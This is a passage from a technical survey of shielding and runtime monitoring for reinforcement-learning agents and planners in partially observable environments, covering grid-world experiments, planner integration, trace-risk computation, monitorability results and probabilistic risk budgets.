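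A reach-avoid shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends. Carr and colleagues illustrate this using a world with three regions. The first is harmless but has no path to the goal, the second always leads to the goal, and the third sometimes leads to a bad state. An agent that picks a region at random spends only a third of its episodes in the second. It may also take a long time to learn that the other two are worse, especially if the third has a shorter path to a reward. The shield blocks the first and third regions from the start, so the agent learns something about reaching the goal from every episode.

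In Avoid, the unshielded agent failed without doing anything unsafe. It learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach, where it lost one point per step and finished with −100. The best possible result was 991, but leaving the corner risked capture and a penalty of 1,000 points. A shield prevents capture, so the agent loses only one point per step while exploring.

Most of the difficulty came from the hidden state. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield. Giving extra reward for getting closer to the goal sped up early learning but sometimes reduced final performance, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Even with the shield, DQN and double DQN struggled to find the best policy, which Carr and colleagues think may be due to a lack of training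 data.

### Information without enforcement

A program that uses a shield has to track the belief support, and this information could help an agent even if nothing blocked its actions. Carr and colleagues therefore trained agents with and without a shield, and in each case with and without the support as an input.

In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn a good policy from raw observations alone, but learned much sooner when it also received the support. However, the support describes only where the agent may be now, not which actions lead to trouble later, so an unshielded agent still has to enter bad states to learn about them. Adding a shield improved results considerably even for agents that already had the support.

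In a stricter test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the list of actions that a shield would have permitted. A shielded agent that received only the observation still did far better. The unshielded agent had all the relevant information, but it had to learn what the list meant by taking actions that were not on it and crashing.

In one run in Obstacle, an unshielded DQN agent's support included two columns. Moving south was useful in one and dangerous in the other. The network estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733, so the agent moved south twice in a row and hit a trap. When the support contained only the dangerous column, the estimate for moving south was −456. The network had therefore learned about the danger, but it still gave south the higher value when the column was uncertain. Moving south was a bad choice even for maximizing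 reward, because caution loses few points. A shielded agent that acts at random still earns about 950 points in this maze (1,000 for the exit, minus one per step).

### Switching the shield off

A shield may be stricter than necessary, and designers may want to remove it once the agent has learned good habits. Carr and colleagues switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 training episodes, and the agents violated the specification in 1,867 of the remaining 4,000 episodes (47%). Until then the shield had blocked every dangerous action, so the agents had never experienced the consequences.

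In the gradual version, the shield acted with a probability that fell from one to zero over time. This let the agent occasionally take a dangerous action and receive the penalty, while the shield still prevented most failures. Violations fell to 27 during training and 5 afterward, and rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept their shields. The training count is low partly because the shield was still active for some of that time, so the later count is a better measure of what the agents had learned.

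Carr and colleagues say in their abstract that agents remain safe after the shield is removed. Five violations are far fewer than 1,023, but no theorem guarantees that an agent will stay safe without its shield, and in a dangerous application even one failure in a thousand episodes could be too many. They recommend removing shields where bad states are unfortunate but not critical. They add that a policy without a shield may be easier to verify, though they do not try to verify one.

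Yang and Yoshida tested the opposite order by adding shields to agents that had already learned without them. Two robots had to reach their targets on a 3 × 3 grid, and each could see one cell in every direction. The permissive shield worked about as well when added after training as when active throughout. In both cases the robots never collided, and they reached their targets more often than in any other setting. Penalizing collisions reduced them faster than training for the targets alone, but some collisions remained and the success rate fell slightly. The conservative shield allowed so few moves that trained robots did little better than random ones.

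### When a shield helps little or does harm

In Evade, the shield barely affected how well the agents learned. It rarely blocked an action, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative, such as scanning the grid to find the other robot. Even without the shield, the blocked actions would very rarely have led to a collision.

The goal in Evade is also hard to find by chance. A random policy reached it in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The guarantee for fair agents sets no time limit, but these episodes lasted at most 350 steps. If the chance of arriving stayed constant over time, an agent with an 8% success rate would need about 4,000 steps on average. Designers can compute a shield that guarantees arrival within a set number of steps, but Carr and colleagues did not test one.

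In Refuel, a shield can make results worse if episodes are short. The rover's movements are partly random, and with luck it can reach the goal in under 13 steps without recharging. An unshielded agent takes this risk and often succeeds. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of energy, so the rover may need several attempts and run out of time. This disadvantage disappears when episodes are longer.

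### Shields inside a planner

Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP, a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each action and picks the action with the best average result. They compared winning regions computed for the whole model with regions computed in parts. For each, they tested one shield that checks only the action the agent is about to take and another that also checks every action in the simulated futures.

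The table shows averages over ten runs. No shielded planner entered an unsafe state, so the table gives the number of visits to such states only for the unshielded planner. The other columns give the total reward.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | Reward, no shield | Whole model, next action only | Whole model, all simulated actions | In parts, next action only | In parts, all simulated actions |
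|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | out of time | out of time | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | out of time | out of time | −119 | 540 |

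Checking only the next action sometimes drastically reduced the reward. The planner then bases its choice on simulated futures that include unsafe actions, which the shield will later block. It may repeatedly head for a shortcut that the shield always blocks. Checking all simulated actions removes this mismatch, and it gave a higher reward in every comparison in the table.

With that design, the shielded planner often earned more than the unshielded one. The difference was clearest in the largest Refuel problem, where the shielded rover earned 934 and the unshielded rover earned −199 and visited an unsafe state 192 times per run. These figures suggest that the unshielded rover ran out of energy and stood still, losing one point per step.

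On the largest Rocks problem, shielding reduced the reward from 1,008 to 540. The unshielded planner sampled a dangerous rock about twice per run but lost only 20 points each time. Whether the shield was worth using depends on whether that penalty reflects the real harm.

Sheng and colleagues describe the extra planning time as negligible. Across all their problems, the shielded planners took from about one-sixth to two and a half times as long per step as the unshielded planner, and never more than 1.5 seconds. The shielded planners were sometimes faster because they had fewer actions to simulate.

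The absence of violations here is partly an empirical result, because the planner tracks only a sample of possible states and can miss an unlikely one. Ten safe runs are weak evidence that violations are rare. If 26% of runs were unsafe, ten safe runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

### Running out of energy

Safety can also depend on a quantity the agent can measure, such as its battery charge. Treating every battery level as a separate state would make the model much larger, so Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, leave the level out of the state and compute a minimum level for each support and action. The shield permits the action only if the battery is at or above that minimum, so the agent can always reach the goal or a charging station in time. They prove that this shield blocks no more than necessary.

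They added the shield to POMCP and ran each problem 100 times, or 1,000 times for the tiger problems. In cells with two numbers, the first is the result with the shield and the second is the result without it.

| Problem | States | Never ran out of energy | Reached the goal | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 85% listening accuracy | 8 | 100% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.4% | under 1 s |
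| Tiger, 60% listening accuracy | 8 | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% | under 1 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 | 64 | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% | 11 s |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 | 400 | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% | 494 s |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% | 65 s |

In this version of the tiger problem, listening uses energy, and the tiger may change rooms while the agent recharges. Opening either door counts as reaching the goal, so the shield keeps the agent from running out of energy but not from opening the tiger's door. It can guarantee success when listening is 85% accurate only because the specification no longer requires the agent to find the safe door.

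The underwater vehicle gains the most from a shield. It drifts with the current and has a noisy position sensor, and without a shield it usually runs out of energy before it arrives. The Manhattan model has far more states than the largest underwater grid, but its shield took much less time to compute. The car always knows its intersection, and only the traffic level is hidden. The model has 22,434 states and 7,478 observations, so each observation leaves three possible states on average, and the supports stay small.

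Manhattan is also the only problem where the unshielded planner reached the goal more often than the shielded one, in 56% of runs compared with 50%. Ajdarów and colleagues attribute this to a fast route that the shield rules out because it carries a small risk of running out of energy. Their explanation is plausible, but with 100 runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Larger and more realistic models

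In 2025, Carr and colleagues repeated the learning experiments with shields computed in parts and then combined. In worlds small enough for both methods, agents with a single shield succeeded in 90% of training runs and agents with combined shields in 75%. After training, both succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for unshielded agents. In worlds too large for a single shield, agents with combined shields learned much better than unshielded agents, converging after about 3,500 episodes, or about 2,000 when training could also start inside the individual parts.

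The violation counts in the 2025 paper add little new evidence. Its counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are probably the same measurements as in the earlier study, because they exactly match that study's averages over six worlds even though the 2025 paper covers four.

Tests in which the simulator differs from the shield's model are more informative about safety. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes one in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The shield had to keep a car from driving fast near a pedestrian at a crosswalk, although its observations arrived up to three steps late. Its model used discrete distances and speeds and assumed that a pedestrian could move one meter in any direction every half second. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian could be three meters from the last known position, so the shield began braking earlier.

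The car never violated the specification, but rounding errors sometimes put it in a situation where the shield had no safe action. A correct shield can never run out of safe actions in its own model, so this problem only appeared because the researchers tested the shield in a different model.

Shields that use supports can have more trouble with cameras and learned perception. If a neural network occasionally mistakes almost any state for almost any other, its output rules out very few states, and the support stays large. William Scarbro and Ravi Mangal tested a support-based shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They found no winning support on a task in which a taxiing aircraft follows the runway centerline by camera, and their version of Refuel had too many supports to compute a shield.

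The methods in the newest experiments with continuous systems give a weaker guarantee than the grid-world shields, which rule out failure at any time. The method in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) limits the probability of failure over a fixed period. It filters a robot's controls by solving a small optimization problem at each step, and it handles beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers in real time. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova tested it in simulation and on a space-robotics platform. It was safer and more successful than existing planners with safety constraints.

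### The missing comparison with verified policies

No experiment described here compares a shielded agent with a verified controller on the same problem. Hudák and colleagues tested verified controllers on larger versions of several of the grid worlds. On an Intercept problem with 130,000 states, their controller had a verified success probability of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for SAYNT. On an Evade problem with 314,000 states, their controller's probability was 0.84. Among models whose size is reported, the largest for which Carr and colleagues computed a shield, even in parts, has about 49,000 states. This difference in model size does not show which method is better, because the verified controllers can still fail, in 1% of runs on Intercept and 16% on Evade, while a shield permits no failures.

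A fair test would give both methods the same model and computing time. It could also use a model checker to compute the exact probability that the shielded agent reaches the goal within 350 steps. The shield's guarantee does not cover this probability, which is what matters in Evade. The computation is possible because a shield that tracks supports has finitely many memory states, so it forms a Markov chain when combined with a finite-state controller and the model.

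The test would also have to specify where the agent learns. All the learning experiments above took place in simulators, where thousands of crashes harm nobody, so a designer could train without a shield and verify only the final controller. An agent that learns in the real world needs protection from its first action. The shield for Intercept took 116 seconds to compute and covered every policy the agent tried over 5,000 episodes. A verified controller would have needed a new proof after each change.

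## Estimating risk while the agent runs

Verified controllers and shields both rely on calculations that cover every run an agent could have. A runtime monitor only has to assess the current run, which is much easier. It also works when the agent's policy is unknown, because it can leave the agent's choices open in its model and calculate the risk for the worst ones.

### State risk and trace risk

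In the landing example from Junges and colleagues, the sensor's errors have known probabilities and become rarer as the plane gets closer to the runway. There is too little data to assign a probability to the vehicle's choice to cross or wait. Such choices are called nondeterministic, and a rule that settles all of them is called a scheduler.

Before the run, the designers assign each state s a state risk r(s). This could be the probability of a collision within the next ten steps, which a model checker can compute. During the run, the monitor receives a trace τ, the sequence of observations so far. The trace risk is

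R(τ) = max over σ of Σ Pr(π | τ, σ) · r(last(π))

The sum runs over every history π of true states with the same length as the trace, and last(π) is the final state of π. Pr(π | τ, σ) is the probability of π given the observations if the scheduler σ makes the open choices. The monitor raises an alarm if R(τ) exceeds a threshold λ.

Suppose a vehicle is standing beside the runway, and its driver either stays or sets off. If the driver sets off, the vehicle is on the runway one step later with probability 0.5 and otherwise still beside it. After that step, a sensor that is right 90% of the time shows a clear runway. For simplicity, let the state risk be 1 if the vehicle is on the runway and 0 if it is not. If the driver stayed, the risk is 0. If the driver set off, there is a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 probability that the vehicle is on the runway and the sensor is wrong, and a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 probability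 that the vehicle is off the runway and the sensor is right. The risk is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. The monitor assumes the more dangerous choice, so the trace risk is 10%.

### Keeping track of the possible states

The usual way to compute such a risk is filtering, which updates an estimate of the current state after each observation and then discards the observation. If the model has open choices but no probabilities, the estimate is a set of states, updated the same way shields update supports, and the trace risk is the highest state risk in the set. If the model has probabilities but no open choices, the estimate is a single belief, updated by Bayes' rule, and the trace risk is the average state risk under that belief. Both updates take polynomial time.

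A model with both needs a set of beliefs, one for each way the open choices could have gone. In the runway example, the monitor has to keep one belief for the case where the driver stayed and another for the case where the driver set off. Schedulers can also choose at random, which adds infinitely many beliefs in between, but the monitor does not need to track these. The average state risk is a linear function of the belief, so its maximum occurs at a corner of the set, a belief that is not a mixture of others.

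The number of corners can still grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct a model with one starting state and n pairs of states, where each pair has a "high" and a "low" member. The world moves to one of the pairs at random, each with probability 1/n. Open choices that the monitor cannot observe determine, separately for each pair, whether the world is in the high or the low state. Each combination of choices gives a different belief, so the monitor has to keep 2ⁿ beliefs for a model with 2n + 1 states. With 20 pairs, that is more than a million beliefs for 41 states.

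The monitor cannot, in general, safely discard beliefs with a low current risk, although doing so would help. In an extended version of the model, each of the 2ⁿ beliefs can become the most dangerous one after some further sequence of observations. A monitor that has discarded that belief will then underestimate the risk.

### Why small probabilities matter

Another shortcut is to remove very unlikely states from each belief. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann could do this when they computed lower bounds for policies, because a state with a probability of 0.5% can change an average over all runs only slightly. A monitor, however, estimates the risk given what has happened in the current run, and a new observation can make an unlikely state the most likely one.

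Suppose a monitor calculates a 99.5% probability that a vehicle is parked and a 0.5% probability that it is moving, then rounds the smaller number to zero. The next reading is 1,000 times as likely if the vehicle is moving as it is if the vehicle is parked. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the vehicle is moving is now 83%, but the monitor still puts it at zero. If only a moving vehicle could produce the reading, the true probability is 100%, and the monitor has no state left that could explain the reading. Junges and colleagues conclude that there is no general limit on the error this kind of rounding can cause.

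### Unrolling the model along the trace

Their alternative keeps the whole trace and turns the question into an ordinary reachability problem. After each observation, the program does the following:

1. It splits every state that can produce several observations into one state per observation.
2. It makes one copy of the model for each observation in the trace, with transitions leading from each copy to the next.
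3. It rescales the state risks to lie between 0 and 1. From each state s in the last copy, it adds a transition to "harm" with probability r(s) and one to "no harm" with probability 1 − r(s).
4. It sends every run that disagrees with the trace back to the start.
5. It computes the highest probability with which any scheduler can reach "harm".

Sending runs back to the start has the same effect as repeating an experiment until it produces the observed readings. Only runs that match the trace can finish, so the share of them that ends in "harm" is the risk given the trace. In the runway example, if the driver sets off, a run reaches "harm" with probability 0.05, reaches "no harm" with probability 0.45, and returns to the start with probability 0.5. The probability x of eventually reaching "harm" satisfies x = 0.05 + 0.5x, so x = 0.1. If the driver stays, x = 0, so the maximum risk is 10%, as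 before.

Apart from the two outcomes, the unrolled model has at most as many states as the original (after splitting) times the length of the trace. There may be exponentially many combinations of open choices, but the program does not have to list them, because linear programming finds the best choice for each state and step in polynomial time. Unlike a filter, the program can use the state risks to search directly for the most dangerous combination. However, its memory use grows with every observation, even in the easiest cases.

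Returning to the start also creates loops, which cause numerical problems when the trace is unlikely. If only one run in a billion matches the trace, almost every run goes back to the start, and an iterative solver may stop long before it reaches the solution. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, tested the older method on 318 benchmarks from several fields. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, it gave wrong results on 171.

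Their new method avoids the loops by asking directly whether the risk exceeds the threshold λ. It computes

max over σ of [ Pr(harm and trace) − λ · Pr(trace) ]

and checks whether the result is positive. In the runway example with λ = 0.05, a driver who sets off gives 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the risk is above 5%. With λ = 0.2, the same driver gives −0.05 and a driver who stays gives −0.18, so the risk is below 20%. The program has to maximize the whole expression at once because the driver's choice affects both probabilities. Dividing the highest probability of harm, 0.05, by the highest probability of the reading, 0.9, would give 5.6% instead of the correct 10%. Since an unrolled model without the return transitions has no loops, a single backward pass through it is enough, and the time this takes is proportional to the model's size.

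### Why one trace is easier than all of them

Junges and colleagues prove that the monitoring problem is P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For POMDPs, by contrast, no algorithm can decide whether the probability of reaching a bad state exceeds a given threshold.

Much of the difference arises because the monitor considers only the trace it has received, not every sequence of observations that could have occurred, and because the state risks already account for the future. The schedulers also make the problem easier because they can base their choices on the true state. A POMDP policy has to make the same choice in any two situations that look alike, which makes the best policy hard to find. But letting schedulers use the true state can make the trace risk too high. If the driver on the runway can see no more than the plane's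 sensor can, the monitor still allows for a driver who knows exactly where everything is.

Even for models with no open choices, the problem becomes hard again when designers ask about all traces of a given length. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) shows that determining whether any of them has a risk above the threshold is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a particular value. The hidden state records one clause chosen at random, and the trace then gives a value for every variable. The world ends in a dangerous state exactly when these values satisfy the chosen clause, so the risk of a trace is the share of clauses that its values satisfy. This share is easy to compute for one given trace, but finding a trace with a risk of 1 amounts to solving the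 formula.

This matters to designers who want a monitor that does no probability calculations during the run, for example because the device has little memory. In one of the paper's examples, a car may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor cannot distinguish the last two. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 10%, and after "dry, icy, icy" it is 59%. For a threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct. It has no missed alarms on unsafe traces and no false alarms on safe ones.

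Checking such a monitor on every trace up to a fixed length is coNP-complete, so the time probably grows exponentially in the worst case. Van der Maas and Junges's program still proved monitors correct on as many as 10²² traces, but one check for false alarms took 82 minutes on a model with only 397 states and traces of up to ten observations. When they instead built monitors by testing them on up to 100,000 sampled traces, the monitors missed alarms in six of 38 benchmarks.

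### How fast the monitors ran

Junges and colleagues tested filtering and unrolling on 50 simulated traces for each of eight models, with a limit of one second per observation. The models are versions of the landing example and of grid worlds like Refuel and Evade. Some versions have a sensor that switches at random between two hidden modes. The table shows how many of the 50 traces each method processed within that limit.

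| Model | States | Filtering, 100 observations | Filtering, 500 observations | Unrolling, 100 observations | Unrolling, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, one-mode sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-mode sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-mode sensor, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 11 |
| Refueling, one-mode sensor | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
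| Refueling, two-mode sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Evade, hidden intentions | 377,101 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| Evade, limited view | 1,001 | 26 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Evade, limited view, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 49 |

Filtering succeeded on the largest model but failed on most traces in one of the smallest. Its speed depends mainly on how many states are compatible with the trace and how strongly the open choices affect the belief. In the Evade model with hidden intentions, the monitor observes everything except the other robot's intended direction, so only a few states are possible at any time. In the versions with a limited view, the other robot can be in many places once it is out of sight.

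Removing beliefs that are mixtures of others was essential. On the airport model with a one-mode sensor, filtering then kept only four or five beliefs on average after 100 observations. Without this step, it did not finish any of the 50 traces.

Unrolling was more reliable on short traces but slowed down as the traces got longer. The table's results are from an exact solver. A faster approximate solver finished all 50 long traces on the larger airport model, but only 35 on the larger Evade model with a limited view, because unlikely traces caused numerical problems.

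The loop-free method removes much of this disadvantage. Češka and colleagues ran it on ten traces of 250 observations for each of four models. On an airport model, the average time per trace fell from 21.7 seconds to 0.42. Better preprocessing alone reduced it to 6.7 seconds. On an Evade model with a limited view, the slowest trace took 1.7 seconds instead of 54.

These experiments measured speed, not how useful the alarms were. The traces came from a simulator that made the open choices at random, while the monitor assumed the most dangerous ones, so some of its alarms may have been unnecessary. Neither paper reports how often that happened or whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent harm.

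### Faults that no monitor can confirm

A fast monitor is of little use if the observations never reveal the fault. For example, the automatic gate from the discussion of winning regions may be broken. Seeing it open would show that it works, but a working gate can also stay shut for any length of time, so no observation can prove that the gate is broken.

*Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) calls a monitor a diagnoser if it establishes with probability one whether a run is faulty or correct. No diagnoser exists for the gate. Deciding whether a given system has one is PSPACE-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Monitoring a single trace can therefore be easy even when it is hard to tell in advance whether monitoring will ever give a definite answer.

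Other definitions require a monitor only to detect faults, not to confirm that correct runs are correct. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) compares two of them. If the monitor must detect every fault within a finite delay, checking whether this is possible takes polynomial time for a single system. If it only has to detect faults eventually, with probability one, the check is PSPACE-complete. For a system made of several interacting modules, the first check becomes PSPACE-complete and the second EXPSPACE-complete, because the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of modules.

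Accepting a small chance of error makes monitoring easier. If the gate is equally likely to be working or broken at first, and a working gate opens half the time, the probability that it works is about 0.1% after it has stayed shut for ten steps, and roughly halves with each further step. By waiting longer, a monitor can make the risk of wrongly declaring the gate broken as small as its designers want. According to Grigore and Kiefer, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether this is possible for a given system. For an agent that has to choose actions, accepting a small chance of error makes the problem harder, since almost-sure reachability (with probability 1) is decidable and limit-sure reachability (with probability arbitrarily close to 1) is not.

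### When each observation has a cost

Observing a system can slow it down or drain a battery, so designers may want a monitor to skip some observations. Grigore and Kiefer require that skipping never reduce the probability of reaching a definite verdict, and ask how few observations the monitor can make on average. They prove that no algorithm can always determine whether this average can be below three, even for systems that have a diagnoser. A monitor that decides when to observe chooses actions with incomplete information, much like an agent in a POMDP, so the proof is a reduction from the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata.

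The problem becomes easy if every observation reveals the system's exact state. The best monitor then skips observations for as long as it can without risking its verdict, and an algorithm can construct a monitor arbitrarily close to the best in polynomial time. Grigore and Kiefer applied this to 11 open-source Java projects, looking for programs that fetched the next item in a list twice without checking in between that one existed. In more than 90% of cases, static analysis of the code gave the answer without any monitoring. In the others, the monitor needed about half as many observations.

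### Requirements that no finite run can settle

A monitor cannot decide whether some requirements are met, even if it sees the full state. In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that must eventually grant every request. The system could still grant a request that has gone unanswered for an hour, and it could ignore the next request even if it has granted every one so far. Every finite run could still lead to success or failure, so a monitor can only ever report that the answer is unknown.

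The objectives from the discussion of decidability differ in what a monitor can confirm while the agent runs. A monitor that sees the state can report that a safety objective has failed as soon as the agent enters a bad state, but it can never confirm that the agent will stay safe forever. For a reachability objective, it can confirm success when the agent reaches the target, but it can confirm failure only if the agent reaches a dead end. For a Büchi objective, such as returning to a charger infinitely often, it can usually confirm neither success nor failure.

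A deadline solves part of this problem. If the system must answer every request within 745 milliseconds, one late answer proves a violation. Grosen and colleagues show that an algorithm can determine whether a requirement with time limits is suitable for monitoring if the designers write it as a deterministic timed automaton, a machine with clocks that never has more than one possible next step. Nondeterministic timed automata can express more requirements, but the question is undecidable for them.

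Interpreting verdicts as probabilities does not make more requirements suitable for monitoring when a monitor has to work for every probabilistic system. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, requires the probability of each verdict to match the probability that the requirement holds or fails. A monitor meets this condition on every such system exactly when its verdicts are correct and complete in the ordinary sense, because a monitor that errs on even one infinite run will fail on a system that always produces that run.

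A monitor with a model of one particular system can still give useful estimates. For example, it can compute the probability that a robot will return to its charger within the next 100 steps, although it cannot establish that the robot will keep returning forever.

### Whether an alarm comes in time

An alarm protects the agent only if a safe response is still available. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* that an alarm can trigger a backup plan, such as aborting a landing. But the trace risk does not show whether such a plan would still work. If a rover has already taken the step that a shield would have blocked and can no longer reach a fuel station, a monitor can correctly report a risk of 100%, but too late to help.

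Whether the alarm comes early enough depends largely on how the designers define the state risk. Suppose a plane needs four steps to climb to safety, but the state risk counts only collisions within the next three. A collision four steps away isn't counted until it is three steps away, when the plane can no longer avoid it. Counting collisions over the next ten steps gives earlier warnings, but it raises the state risk in many situations that would have resolved themselves, so the plane aborts more landings unnecessarily.

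Designers can instead base the state risk on the backup plan. For each state, they compute the probability of a collision if the plane continues for one more step and then aborts the landing. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability exceeds the threshold, so a plane that aborts immediately does so before waiting becomes too dangerous. This method requires a model of the backup plan as well as the landing, and the monitor must finish its calculation before the next step.

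Even a perfect monitor allows risks below its threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a plane that always lands with a 0.9% risk of collision never triggers an alarm, but over 100 independent landings the probability of at least one collision is about 60%. A low trace risk on each run is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe to use repeatedly. The designers also need to know how often the agent takes such risks, which depends on its policy.

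## Shields that tolerate a small chance of failure

A shield can use a risk threshold as a monitor does, but it blocks the risky action instead of raising an alarm. This is often necessary when sensors are noisy, because the support stays large and an absolute shield may have no useful action to permit. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that ignoring sensor faults is too optimistic, while assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to give useful results.

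They demonstrate the benefit of tolerating some risk with a drone that delivers a package between buildings. In each grid cell, the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course. Their shields limited the risk of a crash within the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the 0% limit, the drone took a long detour around a building. With the 3% and 5% limits, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone would. The drones with these two limits learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with the 0% limit, though they crashed more often than the one with the 0% limit. The drone always knew its position in this demonstration.

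### A gate on the belief

In version A of the two-door example, a shield can permit opening a door only if the probability that the tiger is behind it is at most a tolerance ε. A tolerance of 5% lets the agent open a door after a lead of two, where the risk is 3.0%. A tolerance of 1% requires a lead of three, which lowers the risk to 0.55%. A shield that tracks only supports cannot apply this rule, because it needs the belief or, in this simple game, the current lead.

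In a single game, the rule also keeps the risk of the whole run at or below ε for any policy, even one chosen to maximize that risk. Listening is harmless and the agent opens at most one door, so its overall chance of being eaten is an average of the risks at the moment of opening, none of which exceeds ε.

This no longer holds when the agent plays repeatedly. With a tolerance of 5%, the agent has a 3.0% chance of being eaten in each game, and about a 95% chance of being eaten at least once over 100 games. With a tolerance of 1%, the chance over 100 games is still about 42%.

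### Why a limit on each step is not enough

An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps fails with probability 63%, and if it continues forever, it almost surely fails.

Many probabilistic shields ignore the risk an agent has already taken. They permit an action if the agent could still keep its future risk low enough after taking it. Koenighofer and colleagues show the problem with an example similar to this one. An agent chooses four times between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 10%, and its total risk must not exceed 10%, so it can take the risky action only once. But a shield that only looks ahead permits the risky action at every step, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time fails with probability 34%.

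A shield could instead remember the first risk and block a second one, even if the first turned out well. Koenighofer and colleagues note that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and focus on shields that only look ahead. Two recent methods, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also ignore past risk. Under both, the agent can reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The first method then permits the action that comes closest, along with any others of similar risk.

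### Dividing a risk budget

The simplest way to limit the risk of failure over a whole run is to divide the allowed risk among its steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid failure. Each step t has a risk allowance εₜ. The agent takes the first policy's action only if the probability of ever failing would be below εₜ with the backup policy in control afterward. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately.

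Suppose the first policy acts at step t. The backup policy is in control until the first policy acts again, so the probability of failing in that period is at most the step's allowance, εₜ. Over the whole run, the agent's choices therefore add at most the sum of these allowances to the total risk. If the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the designers can limit the risk of a run by limiting this sum. For a run of T steps, they can give each step ε/T. For an endless run, the allowances have to shrink, for example to ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, which soon leaves the agent almost no room for risk.

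Giving each game an equal share of the allowed risk can make the agent wait longer than necessary. If the total risk over 100 two-door games must stay below 5%, each game's share is 0.05%. A lead of four has a risk of 0.097%, so the agent must wait for a lead of five, which takes 7.1 sounds on average, compared with 2.7 for a lead of two. The total risk is then only 1.7%. If the shield instead subtracts the risk taken in each game from a shared budget, the agent can open a door after a lead of four in 41 of the games and still keep the total below 5%.

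Several methods track a budget in this way. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds to each state a number that tracks safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) switches to a safe policy when the remaining budget no longer covers the risk of continuing. *ProSh* (2025) lets the agent plan for different budgets after different outcomes, as long as the average of those budgets approximately matches the current one. But ProSh's budget limits the expected discounted cost, so its guarantee holds only on average and gives little weight to failures far in the future.

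### Safety against freedom

Even with a budget, a shield for probabilistic safety has to block some agents that are already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves this with a small model. A coin flip sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the probability of death must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action only in the first room meets this limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. An agent that takes it in both rooms always dies.

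Suppose the agent is in the first room and chooses the fatal action. The shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in the second room. Blocking the action would interfere with a safe agent, but permitting it in both rooms would let an unsafe agent through. Similar models exist for every limit strictly between zero and one. But when the limit is zero, an absolute shield can guarantee safety without blocking any safe agent.

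Heck and colleagues compare several ways to handle this trade-off:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the run did not go. It never blocks a safe agent, but it permits the fatal action in both rooms, so it does not guarantee the limit.
- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible. It guarantees the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than an absolute shield.
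- A saturated shield guarantees the limit and could not permit any further policy without breaking it. In the example, it might permit the fatal action in the first room only. Heck and colleagues prove that such shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for finding one.
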